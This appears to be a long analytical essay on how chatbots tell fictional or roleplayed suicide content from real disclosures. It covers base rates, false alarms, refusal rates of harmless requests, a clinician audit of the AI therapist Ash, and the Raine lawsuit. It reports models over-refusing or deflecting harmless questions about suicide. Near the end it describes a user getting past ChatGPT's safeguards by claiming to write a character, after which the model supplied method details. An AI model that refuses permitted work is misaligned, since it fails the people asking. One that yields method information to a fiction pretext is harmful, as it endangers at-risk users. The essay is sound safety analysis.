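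Larger collections exist, but researchers usually know less about who wrote the texts. *Automatic identification of suicide notes with a transformer-based deep learning model* combines notes by people who died with online posts by people whose fate is unknown. Its classifier learned to distinguish these texts from prisoners' last statements and neutral posts, neither of which is much like a novel.

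### What poems revealed about poets

Poems are closer to the chatbot's problem, because the "I" of a poem may not be the poet. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman and James Pennebaker compared about 300 poems by nine poets who died by suicide, including Sylvia Plath, Anne Sexton and John Berryman, with poems by nine who did not. They paired the poets by nationality and took poems from the early, middle and late parts of each career, according to UT Austin News' *The language of poets could serve as linguistic predictors of suicide* (2001). They used a computer program to count words in different categories.

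The poets who died by suicide used "I" more often and referred to other people less often than the other poets. The two groups did not differ in their use of sad and happy words, and both used more positive words than negative ones. The program counted every "I" regardless of who was speaking, so the difference in its use is some evidence that the first person in a literary text can reveal something about its author, even though the author has asserted nothing.

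Frequent self-reference is weak evidence about any one author. With only nine pairs, a few unusual poets can shift the average considerably, and Sexton is plausibly one of them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scanning Literary Verse for Literal Clues to Suicides*, her biographer Diane Middlebrook observes that Sexton's intimate, confessional style required her to refer to herself repeatedly. A cheerful poet writing in that style would have done the same. Pennebaker told the newspaper that the method cannot identify one person as at high risk and another as not.

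The extra "I"s also appeared throughout the poets' careers, not only near their deaths, so they might indicate a lasting disposition, but a detector could not use them to judge whether the user is in danger tonight. Words about communication, such as "talk" and "listen", looked more promising. UT Austin News reports that the poets who died by suicide used them less over time, while the others used them more. But *Why Attempt Suicide?*, a psychology blog's account of the study, says that changes over the poets' careers supported neither of the two theories the researchers were testing.

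Other research on "I" partly supports the finding, though it doesn't repeat the comparison of poets. *A Linguistic Analysis of Suicide-Related Twitter Posts* found that posts experts had rated strongly concerning contained more first-person pronouns and more references to death than matched posts on other subjects. The experts had only the posts to judge from, so the result may partly reflect what makes a reader worry. *The Psychologist* reports that among students in treatment for suicidal thoughts, the thoughts took an average of 17 to 18 sessions to resolve in those whose writing focused on themselves, compared with 6 to 7 in those who focused on others. All the students had sought treatment and recovered, and the article calls for replication with other groups.

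A writer's earlier work may be a better comparison than other people's writing. *Potential use of text classification tools as signatures of suicidal behavior* (de Ávila Berni, Rabelo-da-Ponte et al., 2018) compared 46 texts from the last two months of Virginia Woolf's life with 54 from other periods. Because Woolf wrote both sets, the comparison avoids confusing a confessional style with a crisis. But the texts were her letters and diaries, in which "I" meant Woolf rather than a character, and most users have not given a chatbot decades of such writing.

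### DeepSuiMind and the missing author

Language models can interpret sentences instead of counting words, so they might detect despair that isn't evident from any single word. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepSuiMind, a set of 1,308 short texts that hint at suicidal thoughts.

The team based the texts partly on the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly a person associates words about herself with words about life or death. They turned the test's associations into writing instructions, for example to describe someone who feels distant from the joys of life. They also added habits of thought, such as treating one failure as proof of endless failure, and troubles such as unemployment and grief. A language model then wrote the texts, sometimes under instructions not to mention death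 directly. The team kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal ideation.

Eight older language models replied to the texts without being told about any risk. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply was suitable for a suicidal person. A suitable reply had to acknowledge the person's feelings without making them worse, go beyond general reassurance, and encourage the person to seek support from other people. The share of suitable replies ranged from 35.8% for Llama-3.1-70B to 85.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

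In a second round, the models first received a note that the person had been expressing "existential concerns" and an instruction to respond carefully. Li and colleagues conclude that such warnings help. One of their measures supports this, since seven of the eight models gave fewer harmful replies, defined as those scoring below 60 out of 100. But the share of suitable replies fell for six of the eight, and for DeepSeek-R1 it dropped from 60.8% to 34.3%. The note never mentioned suicide, and perhaps it led some models to discuss the meaning of life when they should have suggested calling someone.

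These results measure models' replies, which is not quite the same as measuring detection. A model could recognise the hint and still fail for not recommending outside support. The test also has no harmless texts, so it would not penalise a model for treating every user as suicidal.

The larger difficulty with using DeepSuiMind to tell an author from a narrator is that every "I" in it is a character invented by a language model, and the label records what that character feels. A perfect score would show that a model can recognize a narrator's despair, but not that it can tell whether the author shares it.

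### Cues and how they fail

A reader of message 5 might still feel that some details matter more than others. Four such cues seem reasonable, but the evidence for them is uneven.

**Details that match the user's own life.** Genuine suicide notes contain more names and numbers than simulated ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Shneidman's Formulations Regarding Suicide* (Leenaars and Balance) compared 33 genuine notes with 33 simulated ones and found that the genuine notes more often conveyed a disastrous relationship, a rejection or the loss of someone important. This suggests that people who write about their own deaths include specific details, but it doesn't show that a detector can tell whose details they are. To recognise a fictional heroine's divorce as the user's own, a detector would have to know about the user's divorce, perhaps because the user mentioned it earlier.

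Even when details in a story are confirmed to match the user's life, the character may not share the user's state of mind, because novelists give characters their own streets, jobs and divorces without giving them their own feelings. A user who wants to hide that a story is about her can also change the names, so the absence of a match doesn't rule out a disclosure.

**Present tense and dates.** The genuine notes had many more past-tense verbs and, for their length, slightly fewer present-tense ones, so they don't support the plausible idea that someone in danger would write about the present. They also contained more numbers, but this is only indirect evidence that such a person would mention a particular day, because the numbers could be sums of money or telephone numbers as easily as dates. *Deep cascaded multitask framework for detection of temporal orientation, sentiment and emotion*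 cites research in which adolescents' perspective on time helped to predict suicidal ideation, but that perspective is an attitude to the future rather than a choice of verb tense.

A date matters more when it belongs to the user's own plan, because a worked-out plan is part of the highest grade on the Columbia scale. In fiction, a date may only mark when a chapter takes place. Many novels are also written entirely in the present tense.

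**Interest in means rather than plot.** A user may ask several exact questions about how a character would die and none about why, or about the rest of the story. This is worrying partly because the Columbia form ranks thinking about a method as more serious than a general wish to die. But the form covers a person's own thoughts, not a character's. The inference that a user who asks about a character's method may be considering it themselves is clinical opinion, and none of the studies above tested it.

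Careful researchers ask narrow technical questions, as do crime writers who want accurate details, so both would trigger this cue. The cue would also miss a user who has already decided on a method and has no need to ask about it.

**Loss of interest in the story.** If the user stops naming the characters, doesn't care which ending the chatbot chooses and returns only to the death, the story may have been a pretext, or it may have begun as a story and stopped being one. This too is clinical opinion, and these studies include no measurements to support it. The change also takes several messages to appear, so it can't help in assessing the first message.

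People also lose interest in their stories for ordinary reasons, and a student with an assignment due may never have been interested. A writer who gives her heroine her own wish to die may care about every detail of the story, so her continued interest shouldn't reassure anyone.

Three of these cues are stronger evidence than one only if they are reasonably independent, and a framing can produce several at once. Message 2 reads, "Stay in character as the ship's doctor. I'm the captain, and I'm telling you I don't want to see another morning." The user writes "I" three times, uses the present tense and implies that the danger is close. All of this would be alarming if he were speaking for himself, but a captain in a live scene has to talk this way, so the decision to play the scene explains all three cues. The message has no detail from the user's own life and no question about means, and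 the request to stay in character shows some interest in the game. Its wording leaves the user about as likely to be at risk as anyone else who plays such scenes.

Message 5 is written in the third person and describes the mildest kind of suicidal thought: "Help me with a short story about a girl who wishes she could fall asleep and not wake up. She has my name for now." The user mentions no date or method and is still asking for a story. A detector that counted "I"s or words for suicide would find almost nothing. The only strong cue is that the girl has the user's name, which the user mentions in her own voice, outside the story.

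"For now" supports the innocent explanation that she needed a name and used the nearest one. She could also be using it to take the remark back as soon as she has made it. In one of the patterns behind DeepSuiMind, a speaker reflects on someone else's death in a way that touches on her own wish to disappear. Li and colleagues suggest that such distance can indicate passive ideation, but the paper they cite is about a laboratory measure of depression and does not compare storytellers.

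A reader can reasonably take message 5 more seriously than the same request about a girl called Anna. How much more is a guess, because none of these studies compared people who give a character their own name with people who don't.

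## How often detectors misfire on fiction, research questions and tests

Very few messages to a general chatbot come from people at risk, so even a good detector may raise several false alarms for each disclosure it finds. That ratio depends on the base rate, which is how common real disclosures are among all messages or users.

### How rare disclosures are

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so the first figure comes to over a million people a week.

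The figure for users leaves out people who only hint, and people who think about suicide without planning or intending it, but the figure for messages includes both. Neither figure shows how many users think about suicide without a plan or intent.

OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when cases are so rare. It adds that useful recall requires accepting some false positives, and compares detection to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

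The same false positives can inflate the estimate. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the messages with real signs and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the others. If it flags 500 messages in a million, about 300 of those flags are wrong and 200 are right, and about 222 messages actually have real signs. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for such errors or how it counts a suicidal character in a story.

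Fiction is much more common than disclosure. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, an article about OpenAI's research on its users, reports that 1.4% of the conversations studied were "writing fiction" and another 0.4% of messages were games and role play. The combined 1.8% is 36 times the share with signs of suicidal thoughts. Most of this fiction and role play presumably has nothing to do with suicide. The labels describe the task, not the subject, so a comic poem about a dog and the letter Anna leaves for her sister both count as fiction. So does the story about the girl with the user's own name, whether or not the user is in crisis.

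The share of fiction also varies with who is using the chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing fiction made up 8.48% of Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. That is about six times the share for ChatGPT as a whole. WildChat's users reached OpenAI's models through a third-party chatbot, and perhaps people are more willing to share fiction than personal correspondence.

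The proportion must be far higher on a roleplay platform. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) grouped user-built characters by topic. In one topic, which the study calls possibly alarming, somebody catches the user self-harming and comforts them. A detector there will repeatedly encounter first-person scenes of self-harm that the platform's own characters have set up.

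### A million messages

Three numbers determine precision: the base rate *p*, the recall *r*, and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. The detector correctly flags a share *rp* of all messages and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *p*), so

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Take a million messages and treat OpenAI's 0.05% as the true base rate, which gives 500 real disclosures. A detector with an assumed recall of 90% finds 450 of them. Its precision then depends on the false-alarm rate:

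| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 82% |

A detector that is right about 99% of harmless messages is therefore wrong about 96% of the users it flags. With the 3.1% false positive rate that the larger MindGuard model had in therapy conversations, a detector would be right about just over 1% of the users it flags. This figure understates MindGuard's likely precision in general use, because someone asking for a recipe is much less likely to sound suicidal than a therapy patient is.

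False alarms come mostly from the small number of harmless messages that mention suicide or self-harm. The next table counts these separately, which gives a more realistic calculation for the same million messages.

| Kind of message | Number | Basis for the number | Share flagged (assumed) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real disclosures | 500 | OpenAI's 0.05%, taken at face value | 90% | 450 |
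| Harmless fiction and roleplay about suicide or self-harm | 360 | 1.8% of messages are fiction or roleplay (sourced); 2% of those concern this subject (assumed) | 50% | 180 |
| Other harmless messages about it, such as homework, news and jokes | 1,000 | Assumed | 20% | 200 |
| Everything else | 998,140 | The remainder | 0.01% | 100 |

The detector raises 930 flags, of which 450 are correct, so its precision is 48%. If it never flagged a harmless story, precision would rise to 60%. On these assumptions, fiction accounts for a substantial share of the false flags on a general chatbot, but not most of them.

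The assumption that 2% of stories and roleplays concern suicide or self-harm is the least certain. If the share were 10%, the detector would raise 900 false alarms on fiction alone and its precision would fall to 27%. On a platform where every message was roleplay, with the same 500 disclosures and the original 2%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms on harmless scenes and its precision would be about 4%. A company therefore can't assume that a detector that works tolerably on homework and recipes will work on a roleplay platform.

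Some of the 500 messages in the first row of the table may come from people who are testing the chatbot and don't say so. If one in ten were tests, 45 of the detector's 450 flags counted as correct would be false alarms, and precision would drop from 48% to 44%. Journalists, parents and researchers all send such messages, but there seems to be no published count, so the real proportion could be much smaller or larger.

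### Refusals of harmless requests

Companies do publish a narrower figure for how often a chat model refuses plainly harmless requests. For its late-2025 tests, Anthropic wrote single messages about suicide and self-harm that it considered benign, on subjects such as suicide prevention research. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of them, while Haiku 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused none. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude judges context and users' intent well.

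The 0.075% figure covers only requests that looked harmless, which leaves out the ones most likely to cause a false alarm. It offers some reassurance to the nursing student with an ordinary question about risk factors, but little to the novelist, because her request belongs to the ambiguous group, for which Anthropic has published no result.

A refusal is also only one kind of false alarm. If Claude writes Anna's letter but then gives a helpline number and asks whether the user is safe, a novelist who is perfectly well has still received a crisis response. The published refusal rate doesn't count these responses or the banner on Claude.ai, which fiction about suicide also triggers.

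Anthropic's tests of longer conversations are closer to how a novelist works with Claude over an evening. But they check for both over-refusing and over-sharing, and the published score combines the two. In some of the failures, Claude may have pressed a helpline on someone who didn't need it, and in others it may have told a person in danger too much.

The 2026 system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, don't settle how often its models refuse harmless requests about suicide. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6. Those rates cover every subject in Anthropic's standard safety tests, including illegal drugs. The card did separate suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, which Anthropic had previously tested together, so a separate figure for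 harmless requests about suicide should at least be possible. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports in its summary that the model rarely refused benign requests and that its mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5.

The two models came from the same company within a year, yet one refused 0.71% of harmless requests and the other 0.06% on the same kind of test, about a twelvefold difference. A false-alarm rate applies only to one version of one model, so a figure from late 2025 may be badly out of date for the model a novelist uses today.

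OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT handles signs of danger spread over several chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that in internal tests on conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within one long chat. Across several chats, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

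OpenAI reports that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is mildly reassuring about false alarms, but most everyday chats aren't about suicide, so a detector could misread many novels without affecting the result. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note recording that "the user has written farewell letters" would be highly relevant but wrong if the letters were Anna's. It could also carry over into the novelist's next conversation, even if she only wanted help with a tax form. OpenAI gives no example of this happening and doesn't report how often it does.

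### Questions that clinicians rated low-risk

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested research questions more directly in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. They put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking each model every question 100 times. Clinicians had rated the questions at five levels of risk, from very low to very high. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer questions directly.

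*Beyond Simulations*, the study of the AI therapist Ash, repeated the test with newer models. A language model judged whether each response was direct, meaning it gave the requested information. If asked how many Americans die by suicide each year, a model giving an indirect response might call the question important and ask what prompted it. The table shows how often each model answered the nine questions in the two lowest categories.

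| Model | Very low risk, answered directly | Low risk, answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 100% | 89% to 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.75% | 54.8% |
| Ash | 5.25% | 26.6% |

A student with a harmless question almost always gets an answer from the GPT-5 models, but gets one from DeepSeek V3 about a third to half of the time. Outside the GPT-5 family, every model answered the very-low-risk questions less often than the low-risk ones, even though they are safer to answer. Perhaps the safest questions, such as requests for statistics, mention suicide most plainly, and these models react to the word. With only nine questions, though, one or two unusual ones could produce the pattern.

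The models that freely answered low-risk questions also answered more of the high-risk ones. GPT-5.1 directly answered 78.8% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.2 56.2% and GPT-5 33.6%. Kimi K2 answered 2.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Ash answered none. Much of the difference between the two groups, at least in this test, seems to reflect general willingness to talk about suicide more than skill in telling one question from another.

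Some indirect answers may not be false alarms. The clinicians rated questions rather than people, and no real user was asking. Ash also acts as a therapist, and a therapist can reasonably answer almost anything with "what's bringing this up for you?" *Beyond Simulations* accepts that Ash's reticence could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and recommends that clinicians grade how appropriate the answers were. Indirect answers are harder to justify from a general chatbot. A student who asks for a statistic and gets a question about her feelings instead has received something close to a crisis response.

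### What clinicians found in 20,000 conversations

The audit in *Beyond Simulations* is unusual in covering real users. The team drew 10,000 conversations with Ash from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from people who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The first detector is the safety classifier that runs while Ash is talking to the user. A fast model flags anything possibly relevant, a slower language model checks those flags, and the classifier shows a banner with crisis resources if the second model confirms a risk. The second detector is a language model that the researchers used afterwards as a judge. They ran it four times on every conversation to check for suicidal ideation or self-injury. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and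 a third resolved disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags needed | 1 of 4 runs | 3 of 4 runs |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already detected by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| No suicidal ideation or self-injury found | 231 | 33 |
| Suicidal ideation or self-injury confirmed | 45 | 35 |

In September, clinicians rejected 84% of the flags they reviewed. The team raised the threshold for December because the clinicians couldn't keep up with the false positives, and the rejected share fell to 49%. The judge model also often gave different answers about the same text under the same instructions. In September, it flagged 318 of the 576 conversations in only one or two of the four runs.

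The clinicians saw only the judge's disagreements with the classifier, which are likely to be the doubtful cases, so these percentages don't show how often the judge was wrong overall. Nobody in this part of the audit checked the 456 conversations that both had flagged. The judge's precision could have been anywhere from 8% (if none of those flags were right) to 60% (if all were) in September, and from 16% to 85% in December.

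A second part of the audit avoids this problem. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing either detector's results, and found suicidal ideation or self-injury in six (1%). At the December threshold, the judge had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55%. With only eleven flags, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

The false-alarm rate behind those five mistakes was only 0.84%. Precision reached 55% because disclosures are relatively common in conversations with an AI therapist. If only one in 2,000 cases were a disclosure, precision would be about 5% with the same false-alarm rate and 90% recall. The judge would presumably raise false alarms less often on a general chatbot's traffic, but the rate would have to be far lower to keep precision at 55%.

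The judge made the five mistakes while reading conversations that had already ended, so they didn't cause any user to see a banner. The classifier triggers the banners, and the audit doesn't report how many of those were false alarms. Banners can also appear when a user mentions suicide as part of her past and Ash rightly continues the conversation. The audit is the most thorough published check on real conversations of this kind, and its main purpose was to find disclosures that Ash had missed.

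Across the two months, the clinicians confirmed 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The three exceptions, all from September, concerned self-injury. At the end of the first, the user wrote "SH", an abbreviation for self-harm that was ambiguous in context. In the second, Ash got the user to promise to contact another person but didn't recommend a helpline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without offering resources. That user had received resources a week before, received them again three days later, and left feedback saying that the urge had gone away.

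A clinician might well think Ash handled the third conversation properly. The researchers still counted all three conversations as failures, which was honest because they had set the standard in advance.

The failure rate depends on the denominator. Three failures are 0.015% of 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. But the rate that matters to someone who discloses self-injury is how often Ash fails people who do so. Three of the 80 confirmed cases is 3.75%. If every conversation that the classifier caught was also a real disclosure, and every one of those users saw a banner, the rate falls to three in 536, or 0.56%. The true rate for disclosures that the judge could find is probably between those two. We also don't know how many disclosures both detectors missed. The random sample found none, but it contained only six disclosures.

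### Why test sets give higher failure rates

Published tests give much worse results. *Beyond Simulations* also put ten prompts about self-harm and suicide from the Center for Countering Digital Hate to several models, 100 times each. GPT-5.1 gave a potentially harmful response 44% of the time, GPT-5.2 29%, GPT-5 12% and Ash 0.4%.

GPT-5.1's 44% is its rate of harmful responses to prompts that ask for things a chatbot shouldn't provide. Most users who mention suicide don't ask for those things, so the figure doesn't show what share of them the model harms. Ash's 0.4% also isn't comparable with the 0.38% above, because the test counts harmful content and the audit counts missing crisis resources. The researchers ran the models without the banners and classifiers that a finished product would include.

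OpenAI selects test conversations that are likely to bring out bad responses, because a test on which every model scores perfectly can't show whether the next one has improved. On more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, its October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI states that these error rates aren't representative of average traffic. It estimates that the rate of inadequate responses in actual traffic fell by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the current rate is unknown.

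Easy tests have the opposite defect. All seven models in *Beyond Simulations* responded safely nearly 100% of the time to a set of plainly dangerous requests, including some about suicide, but a model that refused every message would have done at least as well. Of the study's four test sets, only McBain's questions include harmless ones, so only that set could have shown whether the models tend to raise false alarms.

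### Students' homework

Schools offer a different kind of evidence because staff can check an alert by talking to the student. Gaggle, an American company, sells software that scans what students write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. According to records the Associated Press (2025) obtained from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and over 200 of those false alarms came from homework. One former student told the Associated Press that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

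A precision of just over a third is respectable compared with the calculations above. Gaggle's staff review flagged material before they alert a school, which should already have removed the most obvious mistakes. But the figure covers every kind of danger the software is meant to detect, so it can't be taken as the precision for self-harm alone.

Homework, which includes essays and worksheets as well as stories, accounted for about a quarter of the non-issues. It poses the same difficulty as fiction. A student may write about suicide because a teacher has set *Romeo and Juliet*, and the document that the software scans may not include the assignment that explains the subject. An English teacher would know about the assignment, and so would a chatbot if the student had pasted it into the chat.

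Officials in Lawrence were making a judgement when they called an alert a "non-issue". They could ask the student, which no text classifier can do, but a teenager called to the office to explain a poem has good reason to say it was only a poem. Some of the false alarms may have been real disclosures that the student took back.

### Why nobody knows the true rate

No company appears to publish a false-alarm rate for fiction in real traffic. The published figures measure refusals of plainly harmless requests, responses to invented conversations, or a research judge's errors in conversations with a therapist. None gives a separate rate for users who said they were writing a story.

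Companies may have internal figures, but good ones would be hard to produce. The first difficulty is that someone has to label the conversations, and the experts in *Between Help and Harm* reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.55. The clinicians who audited Ash agreed much more closely, on 332 of 343 conversations (97%). That gives a kappa of about 0.9, assuming both reviewers confirmed about the same share.

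The Ash clinicians read whole conversations and answered a narrower question: whether suicidal ideation or self-injury was present and whether Ash had offered help. Most of Ash's users are also talking about their own lives. The clinicians would probably have agreed less often if half the conversations had been short stories. Clinicians also agree less about the proper response. Those who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. So clinicians who agree that a user is probably writing a novel might still disagree about whether a helpline number at the end of the chapter is an error.

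Even when everyone agrees on a label, it doesn't show whether the user was at risk, and the company rarely finds out. A novelist who sees a banner usually closes it and goes on writing, but someone in danger may do the same. The chatbot's maker hears that a user later harmed herself only in exceptional circumstances, and it hears nothing if she didn't. Researchers can't easily ask afterwards either. The conversations with Ash were stripped of identifying details before the clinicians read them, which protected the users but kept the clinicians from checking on them.

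Complaints are a poor substitute because they come from people who were annoyed enough by a false alarm to write in. Someone whose disclosure the chatbot mistook for fiction is unlikely to report it.

A company could still learn more than it publishes now. Random sampling would be slow because, if harmless stories about suicide or self-harm make up 360 messages in a million, as in the example above, a sample of 600 messages would most likely contain none. A more practical method would be to collect several hundred flagged conversations in which the user mentioned a story, a game, a class or a test, and have clinicians read each one in full. Estimating the false-alarm rate as well as the precision would require a second sample, of similar conversations that the detector had not flagged. Besides "at risk" and "not at risk", the clinicians would need a third label for people whose messages leave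 a careful reader undecided, such as the girl who gave a character her own name. The size of that third group would limit how exact any published rate could be.

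## How real disclosures come inside a story, a role or a hypothetical

Most of what the public knows about real disclosures inside a fictional framing comes from families who found the conversations afterwards and took them to lawyers or journalists.

A person in danger can come to write inside a framing by four routes:

- Pretext: she claims to have a novel because she expects the chatbot to refuse her otherwise.
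- Distance: she writes about "my character" because she can't bring herself to write "I".
- Drift: she begins a story or a game in good faith, and over weeks it comes to be about her.
- Suggestion: the chatbot proposes the framing, perhaps by asking whether her question is for a story, and she accepts it.

These routes leave different evidence. Someone using a pretext wants an answer, so her questions may have little to do with any plot. Someone who needs distance may want the chatbot to understand her, and may be relieved by a gentle question. In drift, the early messages really are fiction, so they can mislead a detector that reads the whole conversation. With suggestion, the framing is weak evidence either way, because the user only agreed to it.

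### How people let others know

When researchers interview relatives after suicides, they typically learn that somewhat under half of the people who died had communicated their suicidal thoughts or intentions in some way. The share varies widely between studies, partly because some count only spoken statements while others include letters, hints and gestures. Relatives may also, in hindsight, hear a warning in a remark that meant little at the time, and they don't know everything the person told others.

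Writing is one indirect form of disclosure. A teenager may hand in a bleak poem or leave her diary where her sister will find it. It is unclear how often people do this, and even less clear how often the writing is fiction, because a reader can usually recognise a story as a disclosure only if the author confirms it or comes to harm.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside has had suicidal thoughts herself. In an interview in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), she explained that many people hide such thoughts because they are afraid others will judge them, treat them differently or take choices away from them. Using a fictional character reduces all of these risks, since the writer can still say it was only a story.

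People often miss hints, even from someone they live with. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC prepared for the parents of Adam Raine in their lawsuit against OpenAI, the 16-year-old Californian, who died in April 2025, told ChatGPT that he had leaned towards his mother so that she would see an injury, and that she hadn't said anything. A parent can see a child's face and hear their tone of voice, but a chatbot that receives a hint in a short story has only the story and whatever else the user has typed.

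### Calls that test the listener

Child helplines get many silent calls and prank calls, and counsellors commonly treat some of them as tests. A child rings with an invented problem, or giggles and hangs up, to find out whether the adult gets angry or laughs. If the adult is kind, the child may call again about the real problem. This account is plausible and comes from people with long experience, but good numbers are hard to find because counsellors on an anonymous helpline can't easily tell when a prank call and a later disclosure come from the same child.

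If some chatbot users do the same, message 4 ("Only testing, I want to see what you say") could be honest and still come from someone at risk. The user may want to see how the chatbot responds before deciding whether to tell it more. A chatbot company could study this more easily than a helpline can, because a user's account links the test message to anything the user says later.

In one man's conversations with ChatGPT, something he first said as a test later turned serious, though it wasn't about suicide. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports that Austin Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories and inside jokes, and tested it with questions such as how much a rhinoceros weighs. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it he loved it, just to see the reply, which was "I appreciate you too." In 2025 he told it so again, and it answered "I love you too." By then he was confiding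 in it about a breakup. He died by suicide that October, aged 40. A detector that had correctly classified the first "I love you" as a test would have had no reason to classify the second differently unless it considered the conversations in between.

### Adam Raine and the character

The best-known example of a pretext comes from the Raine case. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that ChatGPT suggested a helpline to Adam "again and again", but that he bypassed its safeguards by telling it he was writing a story. The family's complaint describes a longer and less straightforward sequence of events.

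According to Edelson PC, his first disclosure came in December 2024 and was not framed as a story, role or hypothetical. He wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. By 10 March 2025 he was asking ChatGPT whether it would consider him suicidal, and it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. He also told it plainly that he was going to kill himself that night. ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help, and the conversation continued.

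By 21 March he was asking about methods. ChatGPT answered one general question, then offered more help if he was asking for a piece of writing and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked for something more specific, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was working on a character, and it thanked him for clarifying and answered. Early the next morning, he told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide.

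If the complaint quotes the exchange accurately, Adam's fictional purpose was a pretext that ChatGPT had suggested, since he claimed it almost immediately after ChatGPT mentioned one. His parents' lawyers argue that ChatGPT in effect taught him how to get past its safeguards. A more charitable reading is that ChatGPT was checking what kind of user it was dealing with, much as a pharmacist asks who a medicine is for. But its offer gave him the innocent answer in advance, and it then accepted that answer as sufficient.

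The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to assume good intentions and barred it from asking users to clarify their intent. That seems inconsistent with an exchange in which ChatGPT invited Adam to explain himself. Perhaps the rules allowed it to invite an explanation but not to ask for one directly.

The story about a character also seems to have mattered less than the press summary suggests, because it may explain one of ChatGPT's answers but can't explain most of them. Adam's parents say ChatGPT had been discussing methods with him since January, sometimes while also giving him crisis resources. They say it answered more questions on his last night, and the messages quoted from that night don't mention a story.

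It was also a weak pretext, since Adam had described his own suicidal thoughts to the same chatbot less than two weeks earlier. The message on its own could have come from a novelist, but a careful reader who had also seen the earlier messages would have thought that very unlikely.

ChatGPT may also have introduced a literary framing that Adam had not used. The complaint alleges that in April he described how he imagined his own death, and that ChatGPT praised the description in literary terms and compared it to planning the end of a story. If a reply treats a user's plain disclosure as fiction and he continues in the same style, his later messages will look more like creative writing than the disclosure did.

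### What OpenAI's own system flagged

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

These counts cover self-harm content in general, so they don't show how many of the messages expressed intent. A novelist writing about suicide could also collect hundreds of flags, and her count might also rise as she neared the last chapter. Adam's case is different because he had repeatedly said he was talking about himself. A system that combined his flags with those statements would have had strong evidence of a genuine crisis.

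On the night he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and the complaint alleges that the moderation system scored it at 0% for self-harm. An image classifier given only a photograph has even less context than a text classifier given a single message.

The lawyers also cite OpenAI's report on GPT-5, which includes test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests and 73.5% of the time in longer dialogues. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways. Still, a single-prompt test can't detect the sequence in the complaint, where the chatbot resisted at first and gave way after the user supplied a reason.

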